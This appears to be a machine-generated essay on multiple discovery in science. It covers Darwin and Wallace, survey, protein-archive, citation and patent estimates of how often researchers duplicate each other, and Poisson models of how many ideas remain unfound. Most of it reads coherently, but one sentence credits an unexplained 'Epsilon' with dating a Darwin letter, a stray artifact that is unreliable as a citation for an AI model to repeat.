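# How often researchers have the same ideas, and what limits the search for new ones

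## What does it mean for two researchers to have the same idea?

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently reach the same scientific result. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls such a discovery a *multiple*. A *singleton* is a discovery that only one person or team makes. By Merton's account, observers had been formally noting multiples for at least a century and a half. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150. How common multiples and singletons are affects how much a single researcher's work is worth and how much science loses when someone gives up a line of research. But counting multiples requires deciding when two people have had the same idea, which is hard even for Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, the most famous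 pair in the history of biology.

### Darwin and Wallace

By June 1858 Charles Darwin had spent about twenty years on an unpublished theory of how species change. He then received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist working in the Malay Archipelago, who asked him to forward it to the geologist Charles Lyell. In *To Charles Lyell* (18 June 1858), Darwin wrote that if Wallace had owned Darwin's 1842 sketch, "he could not have made a better short abstract". Even Wallace's terms matched Darwin's chapter headings. On 1 July the Linnean Society of London heard papers by both men, and the printed introduction, quoted in *Darwin and Wallace papers*, credits them with "the very same ingenious theory".

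Darwin and Wallace make the same core argument. In *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, Wallace calculates that a single pair of birds, breeding at a modest rate, would grow to nearly ten million in fifteen years. Bird populations do not grow this fast, so an immense number of birds must die every year. The weakest die, and those best at finding food and avoiding enemies survive. A variety slightly better at both will eventually outnumber its parent species, and will outlast it when drought or a new predator makes life harder. The new form then produces varieties of its own, and the process repeats. Darwin argues in his 1842 sketch that animals vary, their young inherit the variations, and their numbers multiply while their food does not, so new races form.

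The two versions differ on a closer reading. *Wallace's and Darwin's natural selection theories* (Ginnobili and Blanco, 2017) found that in Wallace's essay an advantage is always an advantage in survival. In Darwin's 1844 essay it could also be a song that wins a bird its mate or a plume that carries a seed further on the wind, and Darwin treated the breeder's choice of animals as a further case. On this reconstruction, Wallace had found one part of Darwin's theory. Wallace also denied that we can learn anything about varieties in nature from domestic animals, whereas Darwin had started from them. Darwin told Lyell a week later that this disagreement was their only difference, in a letter (*To Charles Lyell*) that Epsilon dates to 25 June.

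Historians have never settled whether Darwin and Wallace had the same idea. Ginnobili and Blanco cite some who find no theory of natural selection in Wallace's essay, and others who give Wallace the main credit. Some of the alleged differences between the two men's theories are also in doubt. For example, some read Wallace as believing that selection works on groups, whereas Darwin thought it worked on individuals. In *Was Alfred Russel Wallace a Group Selectionist?*, Beccaloni (2022) traces that reading to a misunderstanding of what Wallace meant by "variety".

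### Kinds of duplication

It also matters how the second researcher got the idea. If one took it from the other, the case is *copying*, and it is not evidence of how often people reach the same idea independently. Darwin immediately feared being accused of this. He pointed Lyell to the 1844 essay, which the botanist Joseph Hooker had read years before, and to a summary he had sent to the American botanist Asa Gray. Later writers still accused him of owing Wallace more than he admitted, and some scholars argue that Wallace's manuscript should have arrived in May or early June, before Darwin told Lyell about it. Even if they are right, borrowing could only have affected what Darwin wrote after the manuscript arrived, because his drafts of 1842 and 1844 are more than ten years older than Wallace's first paper on the change of species.

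Independence comes in degrees. Darwin and Wallace had both read Lyell's *Principles of Geology* on their travels, both linked the discovery to reading Thomas Malthus on population, and both found clues in the distribution of animals on islands and continents. They could reach the same idea without seeing each other's notes because they had read many of the same books. Merton thought this was normal in science, where people far apart respond to the same intellectual and social forces.

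Timing separates two further kinds. In *independent simultaneous discovery*, the finds fall close together, as when the chemists Joseph Le Bel and Jacobus van 't Hoff both proposed the tetrahedral carbon atom in 1874. In a *rediscovery*, the second finder reaches the idea years later, unaware of the first. Darwin and Wallace published natural selection simultaneously, but judged by when each had the idea, Wallace's find was a rediscovery, since Darwin had sketched a limited form of the theory by the end of 1838. In *anticipation*, or scooping, someone else reaches the same result independently and publishes it first. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, anticipated both men by publishing the principle in 1831. Darwin at first denied having read him, but Darwin Then and Now's *Parallel Natural Selection Concepts* quotes Darwin later granting that Matthew saw its "full force".

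In *partial overlap*, two finds share a core and differ in the rest, which is what Ginnobili and Blanco think happened in 1858. In *crowding*, many people work on the same problem but have different ideas about it. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, for example, had also tried to explain how species change, but he proposed that animals alter their organs through their own efforts, an explanation Wallace tried to make unnecessary in his essay. Many people may work hard on one problem while every idea remains a singleton, so counting the people who work on a topic doesn't show how often they duplicate each other's ideas.

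### How finely to describe an idea

Whether Darwin's idea was a multiple depends on how much detail the description includes. Many people before him had proposed that species change over time. Darwin said his only novelty was the attempt to explain how they change, in a remark quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *On the Origin of a Theory*. At least three people independently had the idea that species change because the better-adapted variants survive and breed, if Matthew counts. Only Darwin had the idea in 1858 that one principle covers survival, the winning of mates and the breeder's choices, if Ginnobili and Blanco are right. The text of the *Origin of Species* is a singleton, since nobody thinks Wallace was about to write the same book. Darwin drew a similar distinction in the first hours of his distress, when he told Lyell that his originality would be "smashed" but that the book would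 keep whatever value it had, because all the labour lay in applying the theory.

The share of discoveries that count as multiples falls from nearly all to none as the descriptions of them become more detailed. So a percentage means little unless we also know how detailed the descriptions were.

No level of detail is correct for every purpose, but a sensible way to choose one is to ask whether the second discovery could have achieved what the first did. Ginnobili and Blanco argue that if the theory of natural selection succeeded because it unified so many kinds of case, and only Darwin's version could unify them, then nearly all its achievements are due to Darwin. That seems too strong. They measure Wallace's essay against the mature theory of the *Origin*, but the essay fills about ten printed pages and the book several hundred, so the essay was always likely to seem like only part of the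 theory. A gap in an 1858 essay also doesn't show that the gap would have stayed open. Wallace himself reluctantly came to accept some of the wider applications, and other people could have supplied them.

Economists have had the same argument about marginal utility, the value to a buyer of one more unit of a good. Their textbooks credit Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras with discovering it independently, but John Hicks complained in 1934 about the habit of classifying the three together. They look much less alike to a historian who reads each for what he was trying to explain than to one who cares mainly about the tool they shared.

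Don Patinkin, another economist, proposed a stricter test in 1983, under which a discovery counts as someone's own only if it was the central message of that person's work. He applied it to claims by admirers of the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and of the Stockholm School in Sweden that these economists had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. He rejected both claims, as *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* recounts. The test guards against hindsight, because a reader who already knows a theory can find it in old remarks whose authors made nothing of them. Wallace passes easily, but Matthew fails because he put his version mainly into the appendix of a book on timber for warships.

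*Keynes's German Contenders* objects that focusing on the central message of a particular work neglects the established sociological theory of knowledge. A plainer difficulty is that Patinkin's rule suits the question of who deserves credit better than the question of whether an idea would have turned up anyway. Matthew's appendix is good evidence on the second question, because it shows that a man with quite different concerns could reach the same idea. A count that follows Patinkin's rule will find fewer multiples than one that does not, but both can be correct because they count different things.

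### Convergence or many choices

The arguments over single cases rest on two general views of how researchers spread out over the *idea space*, the set of ideas that could be proposed in a field, whether or not anyone can reach them yet.

On the first view, researchers converge on the same ideas, and it hardly matters who the particular researcher is. Merton argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Able people who read the same books and want the same rewards will see the same opportunities, so a good idea does not go unnoticed for long. A reviewer in the London Review of Books contrasts two explanations for this convergence. Some people think that enough data makes the right inference irresistible. Others look to social conditions, and point out that Darwin and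 Wallace both came from an island full of industrial competition.

On the second view, an idea worth having is a bundle of choices (which problem, which method, which material, what to leave out), and two people seldom make all the same ones. Suppose that a project involves ten independent choices, each with five equally attractive options. Two researchers would then match on all ten about once in ten million tries. But if training and fashion lead everyone to the same favourite option nine times in ten, the chance of a complete match rises to about one in eight, even though the number of possible projects has not changed. The two views disagree about how strongly common knowledge and common incentives pull people towards the same few options, and about how many of the ten choices have to match before two projects count as one idea.

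The two views differ on how much a researcher adds. If Darwin had died in 1857, Wallace would still have had the principle in early 1858, so on the convergence view Darwin's contribution to it was a matter of timing, and the value of any discovery is roughly the time until someone else would have made it. On the other view, the next person may never come. If researchers converge, the tenth person on a problem mostly repeats the work of the other nine and brings the answer forward a little. If they don't, that person may well contribute something nobody else would have thought of. When a laboratory closes or a student changes subject, convergence implies only a delay, but without it the loss could be permanent.

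Merton accepted that researchers converge on the same discoveries, but he didn't consider the extra discoverers useless. He observed that when several people make the same discovery, we know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. A funding body that cuts the number of teams on a hard problem from three to one may therefore make a near-certain discovery unlikely. Some published findings, like Matthew's, also go unnoticed until someone else makes them again, and a discovery is more likely to be noticed if several people announce it. Merton still thought genius mattered, because although a great scientist's discoveries would all have been made eventually, it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make them.

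### Singletons as forestalled multiples

*Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) goes further, arguing that multiples are the normal case and that singletons need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a passage in which Merton asserts that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this account, many singletons are forestalled multiples. One team publishes, the others read the paper and drop the project, and only the first team is recorded as the discoverer.

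He had some evidence. Scientists keep early work secret, rush to publish and fight over priority, as if they had rivals close behind them. And sometimes the first person to discover something doesn't publish it, so others don't know it has been found. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again.

Neither kind of evidence is enough to establish the claim. Fear of rivals shows that scientists believe others are close to the same discovery, but a crowded field would produce the same fear even if the rivals were working on the same problem and heading for different solutions. The Cavendish cases are a biased sample, since historians most readily recognise in an old notebook what later science has established. They could mistake a correct finding that nobody has repeated for an error. The phrase "in principle"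 also makes the claim vague. It sets no deadline, so a defender can always reply that the second discoverer would have come in time, and it doesn't specify how closely the second discovery would have had to resemble the first.

The basic difficulty is that once a result is published, nobody can observe whether its readers would have found it themselves. A fair test would require fixing the description of the discovery beforehand, allowing a stated number of years, and looking for cases in which the first finder's result never reached the people who might have repeated it.

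## How often do researchers reach the same result independently?

The oldest evidence on how common multiples are comes from lists of cases, such as Ogburn and Thomas's list of nearly 150. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that Merton later collected 264 and that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reached 1,434 after ten years of searching by hand. Even Simonton's list must be far from complete if Merton was right that the history of science holds thousands of such cases.

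These lists can't show how often researchers reach the same result independently, however long the lists get. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove only that two people can have the same idea. Their compilers looked for multiples and recorded the ones they found, but made no matching list of discoveries made only once. The growth from 150 cases to 1,434 mostly reflects how long people looked. Simonton's cases run from 1350 to 1990, or about two a year, but science surely produced more multiples than that. The lists also favour famous discoveries with quarrelling claimants, such as calculus and the telephone, over routine results that two chemists happened to publish in the same year.

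Measuring the rate at which researchers reach the same result independently requires choosing a population of people, projects or papers before knowing where duplication occurred. A few studies have done this.

### Asking scientists

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966. He reported that more than 60% of them had, at least once in their careers, made a discovery that another scientist published first (Hagstrom 1974, *Competition in Science*). Clancy puts the sample at 1,947 academics and the figure at 63%, with 16% reporting that it had happened more than once.

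These figures cover whole careers, so they are not duplication rates per project. A scientist who has done fifty projects has had fifty chances to be anticipated. Hagstrom also asked about current work, and 1.2% of respondents said someone had already anticipated them on it. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project and that the risk stays constant, which gives a risk of about 2.5% per project.

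The two answers are hard to reconcile. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about forty projects to have a 63% chance of being beaten to a result at least once, and many of the people Hagstrom surveyed can't have done that many. The figure for current work is probably too low, since scientists who are beaten to a result often drop the project, which then no longer counts as current. The career figure may be too high, because Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery, and someone who still resents a rival's paper may remember it as more similar than it was.

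### Races to solve a protein

To avoid relying on memory, Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Journals require biologists to upload a structure before publication. The archive keeps the upload confidential until the paper is published, usually for two to six months, and releases it after a year if no paper appears. The archive therefore has dated records of projects that researchers finished without knowing of one another's work, including some that were never published.

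Hill and Stein counted two structures as the same protein if the archive grouped them together because their amino-acid sequences were at least 50% similar. Team A scoops team B if A's structure becomes public after B has uploaded its own but before B's is released. This timing rules out copying, since B finished before it could see A's result.

In one such race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, were both working on the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week ahead of Leiden. Irvine's structure came out in June with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's came out in August with a paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, where the Leiden team wrote that Irvine's arrangement of the two proteins was "essentially identical with ours".

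Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. These races involved 3,279 projects, just under 5% of the total. A given project had a 2.9% chance of losing a race. (Clancy describes the 2.9% as a share of proteins, but in the published paper it is a share of projects.) The chance of losing was 8.1% in a subsample of high-profile work, in which one of the racing teams had published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser learned of its defeat early.

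To estimate the share of discoveries that are multiples, though, we should count proteins rather than projects, because most uploads are follow-ups to a structure that somebody has already solved and so could not have been first. The archive contains 30,153 groups of proteins at the 50% level, and dividing the 1,611 races by that number gives about 5% of proteins. This figure is rough, because the groups cover the whole archive and not just the years studied, and one group may contain several races.

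Losing a race to publish does less harm than structural biologists expect. Losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but 85% of the losing projects were still published. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27% and the loss of citations at 59%. Even compared with the 8.1% rate for high-profile work, the fairer benchmark, they overestimated the risk by a factor of three. The fear of rivals that Merton took as evidence for his view was therefore greatly exaggerated in structural biology, the only field where anyone has checked it against a record.

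It is unclear how far the 5% rate applies to other fields. A protein has one structure to find, and 91% of the solutions use the same technique, so two teams that choose the same protein will almost certainly produce the same result. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where several papers on the minimum wage and employment may appear around the same time but differ in method, setting and approach. Such papers crowd a topic without duplicating each other, so the rate of duplication in economics may well be lower.

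### Shared words, joint citations and rival patents

Most fields have no archive of finished projects, so researchers have looked for signs of duplication in the text of published papers. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) did this by tracking new technical terms. According to Clancy, they built a dictionary of terms from the field's 1991 to 2006 papers, then looked for new terms that appeared between 2007 and 2011 and were still in use in at least one later year. They found 3,488 such terms, of which 197 (5.6%) first appeared in two or more papers in the same year.

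A shared term is weak evidence of a shared idea. New terms in this field usually come from another discipline, so two papers may borrow the same word from the same source and use it differently. The same author may also have written both papers. Painter and colleagues used citations and co-authorship to test whether 22 simultaneous innovative papers were independent, and judged that 19 were. But that is a small and select group, and two authors who don't cite each other may still have heard the same conference talk.

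Michaël Bikard's 2020 study used citations to identify "idea twins". When later authors repeatedly cite the same two papers together inside one pair of brackets, they are probably crediting both with the same finding. Clancy reports that Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The paired papers tend to use similar wording and to be published close together in time, often back to back in the same journal issue.

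PubMed holds 29.3 million papers, or about 2,700 for every pair in Bikard's collection. But most of those papers could not have qualified, because each twin needs at least five citations, and at least three of the papers that cite both must be available in full text. If one PubMed paper in ten met these conditions, there would be a pair for every 270 eligible papers. If one in a hundred did, there would be one for every 27, which is close to the rate for proteins. Bikard's collection is useful for comparing what happens to twins, but we can't get a rate from it without knowing how many papers were eligible.

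Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever invented first, even if somebody else applied first. When two applications claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an *interference* to decide between them. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications the decisions probably came from and gets 0.02%.

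That is less than a hundredth of the share of protein projects that lose a race, and I don't think it measures how often inventors duplicate one another's work.

An interference required both inventors to apply for a patent, and an inventor who found a rival's patent had little reason to apply. The patent office also had to notice the overlap and judge that the two sets of claims covered substantially the same invention.

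| Study | Population | What counts as duplication | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | US academic scientists, 1966 | The scientist reports that someone has already anticipated the current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project | Too low, because losers drop projects |
| Hill and Stein | 67,297 protein-structure projects, 1999–2017 | A rival's similar structure comes out between a team's upload and its release | 4.9% of projects in a race; 2.9% lose one | Too low, because teams that lose earlier don't count |
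| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 lasting new terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduce the term in the same year | 5.6% of terms | Too high, because a shared term need not be a shared idea |
| Bikard | 29.3 million PubMed papers | Later papers repeatedly cite the two together | 10,927 pairs, or one per 2,700 papers | Far too low, because most papers could not qualify |
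| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | About 6.3 million successful US patent applications | The patent office rules on competing claims | 1,329 decisions, or 0.02% | Far too low, because few rivals get as far as a ruling |

Clancy concludes that 2–3% is a reasonable figure for academic papers, but two of the three estimates behind it fall in that range only after he adjusts them. He doubles Hagstrom's 1.2%, and he roughly halves the 5.6% for new terms on the grounds that some authors were counted twice. The protein figure is in the range without adjustment, but it covers only the last few months of a project.

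### Do breakthroughs come in multiples?

Li and colleagues argue that breakthroughs, unlike average papers, usually do have more than one discoverer. They rely on the *disruption index*, a measure of whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. To calculate it for a given paper, one sorts later papers into three groups. Let *Nᵢ* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *Nⱼ* the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *Nₖ* the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is then

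*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*)

*D* runs from 1, when the later papers that cite a paper cite none of its references, to −1, when they all cite its references too. Suppose 80 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 20 cite both, and 140 cite only the references. Then *D* is (80 − 20) / (80 + 20 + 140), or 0.25.

Li and colleagues split the index into two factors. One is the balance among the paper's own citers, (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ*), which is 0.6 in the example. The other shrinks this balance more when the references still receive many citations. Citations are so unequally spread that a paper's most-cited reference typically accounts for about 40% of the citations to all its references, so *D* depends mainly on whether the paper is cited more than that one reference. At that share, a paper with a balance of 0.6 gets above 0.2 only if its most-cited reference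 has fewer than four-fifths as many citations as the paper. Li and colleagues describe such a paper as *displacing* that reference.

They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a *D* above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. They count papers in the same group as multiples, reasoning that the papers displaced the same predecessor. For example, Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness.

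Church and Turing are a good case for this approach. They used different formal tools, but both showed that no mechanical procedure can decide whether any given logical statement is provable, and either proof would have been enough on its own. The DNA example is a weaker case of independence. Li and colleagues write that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, and that both pairs displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. But Watson and Crick had access to Franklin's data when they built their model.

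Two papers can displace the same earlier paper without sharing an idea. Li and colleagues compare displacement to light bulbs replacing candles, but gas lamps also replaced candles, and they are a different invention from light bulbs. Their statistical evidence is that a highly disruptive paper shares a field label with its most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. But there are only 292 labels, one of which is "molecular biology", so a shared label shows only that the two papers belong to the same field. Two papers that displaced the same predecessor could still have solved different problems, or the same problem in different ways, and whoever wrote the later one may have read the earlier one.

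The groups are also weak evidence that discoveries are inevitable. Li and colleagues found that group sizes have a long tail, with a few very large groups, where Merton's chance model would predict a thinner one. They found the same pattern in Merton's list, Simonton's list and the protein races. But the two historical lists contain only multiples, so they can show how many people made each discovery but not what share of all discoveries had a single finder.

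The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that important work is duplicated more often than ordinary work. Protein projects that were in a race averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the risk of losing was higher in the high-profile subsample. Important proteins probably attract more teams. But 8.1% is far too low to show that breakthroughs normally have a second discoverer.

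### Twins that cite each other

The disruption index is also unreliable for finding multiples because it can give some of its lowest scores to papers that are plainly multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, traced this to one twin paper citing the other. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and separately François Englert and Robert Brout, explained how particles could acquire mass. Higgs cited the other paper. Later papers that cited both therefore counted as citing Higgs together with one of his sources, which moved them from *Nᵢ* to *Nⱼ*. Higgs's paper has a *D* of −0.27, among the lowest of all papers, but would have had 0.28 without that citation.

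The same thing happened to the papers in which two teams announced the J/ψ particle in November 1974. The papers appeared in the same journal issue and cited each other. One paper's score fell from 0.80 to −0.64 and the other's from 0.085 to −0.11. None of these three papers would pass a cut-off of 0.2, so a search like Li and colleagues' would probably miss some of the clearest cases of independent discovery in modern physics while including papers that merely build on the same earlier work.

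The index also may not pick out breakthroughs. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the citation network while keeping each paper's number of citations and references the same, Nobel Prize-winning papers still scored highly. Once they accounted for citation counts, *D* had no statistically significant relation to whether a paper had won a Nobel Prize or been named a milestone by the American Physical Society.

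Their alternative gives each paper two positions in an abstract space. A computer learns these positions by following random chains of citations. The *past vector* is close to the work the paper draws on, and the *future vector* is close to the work that draws on the paper. The further apart the two vectors point, the more disruptive the paper. Because the positions depend on the whole network, one citation between twins hardly changes them.

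Kim and colleagues also used the future vectors to look for multiples. If later physicists use two papers for the same purposes, the papers' future vectors should be close together. For the known simultaneous discoveries in the physics data, each twin was the other's nearest neighbour. Kim and colleagues then searched 332,518 physics papers for nearest neighbours published in the same year and found 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations, leaving out reviews, and classed 64 of them as simultaneous discoveries.

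That 80% includes 30 papers whose authors had spread one finding over several publications. Only 34 of the 80, or 43%, were independent discoveries. A paper counted as one if it acknowledged its counterpart, as when one team wrote that it had recently become aware of similar work by another group. Such an acknowledgement is good evidence of a duplicate, but the test misses authors who never learned of the other paper or preferred not to mention it. The method is a promising way to find candidates, but it doesn't yet give a rate, because 80 famous papers are a poor guide to the other 36,000 or so.

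### Hidden duplicates and false ones

The largest uncounted group is probably the researchers who were scooped before they finished. Hill and Stein's main count includes a team only if it had already uploaded its structure when the rival's came out, and the wait between upload and release lasts a few months. Biologists typically upload one to two years after collecting their data. If a project lasts twenty months from data collection to release, with the last four coming after the upload, and the risk of being scooped is the same every month, then a 2.9% risk over those four months becomes about 14% over all twenty. The risk may well not be constant, but the calculation shows how much duplicated effort a count of finished projects could miss.

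Some teams that are beaten early continue their projects in a different direction. Hill and Stein examined teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival released one. Those that persisted took 1.4 years longer than teams beaten after uploading. They put more structures into their papers, and their titles were less likely to mention "structure" and more likely to mention "function", "mechanism" or "analysis". Many also used the winner's structure to help solve their own. A reader who compared only the published papers might not realize that the two teams had once been working on the same problem.

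Hill and Stein also left out races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart, or in which an editor published the two papers side by side. These exclusions make sense for measuring the penalty for coming second, which requires a clear loser, but they remove some of the most obvious multiples from the count.

Methods based on citations also miss duplicates because readers may largely ignore one of the twins. When a team with a strong reputation beats a little-known one to a protein, it gets 65% of their combined citations, but the little-known team gets only 46% when it wins. Bikard's method relies on later authors citing both papers together, so it will tend to find twins of similar standing and overlook a duplicate from an obscure laboratory.

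Loose matching, by contrast, can overstate the count by treating two papers that share a word, a field or a predecessor as one discovery. The 30 split publications in the physics sample show how easily even a good algorithm can mistake one team for two. Even the protein count depends on how similar two structures must be to count as a match. Hill and Stein suggest that their respondents overestimated the risk of being scooped partly because they were thinking of any paper that overlapped with their own, while the archive shows only closely related structures. If so, some of the gap between 27% and 8.1% comes from different standards for what counts as the same idea.

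The rate also depends on how freely researchers talk about unfinished work. A team that hears of a rival early can change course before duplicating the rival's results. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared Hagstrom's survey with a similar one about thirty years later and found that secrecy had increased, most of all in experimental biology. By 1998 only 13% of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. Fear that someone else would publish first was the concern most closely tied to this secrecy. In structural biology, an extreme case, 80% of the researchers Hill and Stein surveyed rarely or never circulate a paper before publication. In a more open field, researchers may complete fewer duplicates even if just as many of them start with the same idea.

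## What do duplication rates reveal about the number of ideas left to find?

Clancy estimates that rivals beat academics to only 2–3% of their results. A rate that low is compatible both with a field that has hardly started and with one that has almost finished, because how often researchers have the same idea depends mostly on how strongly they favour the same ideas. If they chose ideas at random, the low rate would suggest that they had barely begun exploring the possibilities, since people who pick numbers at random from a long list rarely pick the same one.

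### When two searchers coincide

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a searcher arrives at idea *i*. The full set of these probabilities is the *search distribution*. Two independent searchers with the same distribution both arrive at idea *i* with probability *pᵢ* × *pᵢ*, so the chance that they arrive at the same idea, whichever it is, is

*C* = Σ *pᵢ*²

The *effective number of ideas* is 1/*C*. If a field has a million equally likely ideas, *C* is one in a million and the effective number is a million. If researchers favour some ideas over others, the effective number is smaller than the actual number. The project with ten choices, described earlier, has almost ten million possible versions, but its effective number is about 8 when researchers favour the same options.

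Among *n* searchers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and multiplying this by *C* gives the expected number of pairs that coincide. To find how many distinct ideas the searchers will produce, note that all *n* of them miss idea *i* with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore

*D* = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

Suppose a thousand searchers each pick one of a million equally likely ideas. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the same idea, so we should expect about 0.5 matching pairs and almost a thousand distinct ideas. Now suppose 100 favoured ideas share half the probability equally, and the remaining ideas share the other half equally. About 500 searchers then pick favoured ideas, roughly five for each. The expected number of matching pairs rises to about 1,250, and the number of distinct ideas falls to about 600.

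With a billion ideas instead of a million, but the same 100 favourites, about 1,250 pairs of searchers would still choose the same idea. Spreading the half of choices that go to favourites over 200 ideas instead of 100 would halve that number. So would splitting the searchers into two equal groups with different sets of 100 favourites, because searchers from different groups would almost never choose the same idea. The same arithmetic applies to students, laboratories or copies of an AI system. Once their choices are concentrated on a few ideas, the amount of duplication depends on how concentrated they are, and the size of the space has little effect.

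A low value of *C* shows that the space is large, since the effective number of ideas can't exceed the actual number, but a high value doesn't show that the space is small. In the example with 100 favourites, the effective number is 400, and a space of 400 equally likely ideas would produce just as many coinciding pairs. A second thousand searchers would find only about 30 more ideas in the space of 400, because the first thousand would already have found nearly all of them, but about 500 more in the space of a million.

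### The Poisson model

The usual way to get from a duplication rate to a number of unfound ideas is to assume that every idea is equally easy to find. If many searchers each have the same small chance of finding an idea, the number who find it follows a *Poisson distribution*. Let μ be the mean number of finders per idea. The probability that an idea has exactly *k* finders is then

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−μ) μᵏ / *k*!

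The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied this model to multiples in 1963. Simonton later built on it to argue that chance could explain them without appeal to the spirit of the age.

At μ = 1, out of every thousand ideas about 368 have no finder, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more. Of the 632 ideas that someone finds, 42% are therefore multiples. For other values of μ, the share of found ideas that are multiples is

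1 − μ / (*e*^μ − 1)

When μ is small, this share is close to μ/2, so a duplication rate of 3% gives a μ of about 0.06. The probability that an idea has no finder is then *e*^(−0.06), or 94%, which means there are about sixteen unfound ideas for every found one. Clancy's figure is the share of projects that rivals beat, rather than the share of ideas that are multiples, but in the Poisson model the share of finders who come second or later is also close to μ/2 when μ is small.

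On this model, Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable would require far more duplication than anyone has measured. For researchers to find 99% of ideas, μ would have to be about 4.6, and 95% of the ideas they found would be multiples. But Merton held that publication prevents most of the duplicates that would otherwise occur, whereas the Poisson calculation assumes that researchers keep working on an idea even after others have published it.

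### News and easy ideas

News of a discovery can keep the duplication rate low even when hardly any ideas remain. Suppose that each unfound idea in a field has a 12% chance of being discovered each year, and that everyone hears of a discovery three months after it happens. A rival then has only three months to make the same discovery independently, so about 3% of discoveries will have a second finder. After thirty years, researchers will have found 98% of the field's ideas, but under the Poisson model the 3% rate would imply that 94% were still unfound.

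Measured duplication rates mostly leave out researchers who changed course when a rival published. A low rate may therefore mean that ideas are plentiful, or that researchers hear about one another's results quickly and move on.

Some ideas are easier to find than others, which distorts the estimate in the other direction. Suppose 100 easy ideas have an average of one finder each. Researchers will find about 63 of them, and about 26 of those will be multiples. Suppose another 800 discoveries come from a stock of obscure ideas so large that no two researchers find the same one. The duplication rate is again about 3%, since 26 of some 860 discoveries are multiples. The rate would be the same whether the obscure stock held a million ideas or a billion, so the Poisson estimate of sixteen unfound ideas for every found one could be far too low.

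One error makes the number of unfound ideas look too high and the other makes it look too low, so the direction of the overall error is unknown. King's *Variance Specification in Event Count Models* deals with both problems for event counts in general, such as the number of wars in a year. When some events are more likely than others, the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. When one event makes the next less likely, called *negative contagion*, they vary less. These effects can partly offset each other, so a field with both could produce counts that look Poisson even though neither assumption of the model holds.

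The long-tailed counts that Li and colleagues reported suggest that the spreading effect is usually stronger, but a long tail doesn't show what caused it. Rockhold and Kilpatrick (1981), in *Methods of Discrimination Among Stochastic Models of the Negative Binomial Distribution*, study a long-tailed distribution that several processes can produce, including proneness, in which some cases are more likely than others from the start, and contagion, in which each event makes the next more likely. For discoveries, proneness would mean that some ideas are easier to find. Contagion could mean that an announcement draws rivals to the problem, or that a famous discovery encourages more people to claim they made it first. These processes can produce the same list of multiples, even though they have different implications for how many ideas remain.

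### Does the Poisson model fit?

Because the historical lists contain only multiples, researchers can fit the model only to the proportions of doublets, triplets and larger groups. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3. A list with one triplet for every three doublets therefore suggests a μ of 1, which implies that 37% of ideas have no finder. Two counts are weak evidence for that conclusion. Historians are also more likely to hear of a discovery with three claimants than one with two, which would make μ look too high.

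In two 1983 papers, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner challenged Simonton's use of the Poisson model. They argued that each announcement of a discovery makes it less likely that someone else will make the same discovery, and that a model with this effect, called negative contagion, fits the historical record better than the plain Poisson. *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (Simonton, 1986) analyzes their model in response.

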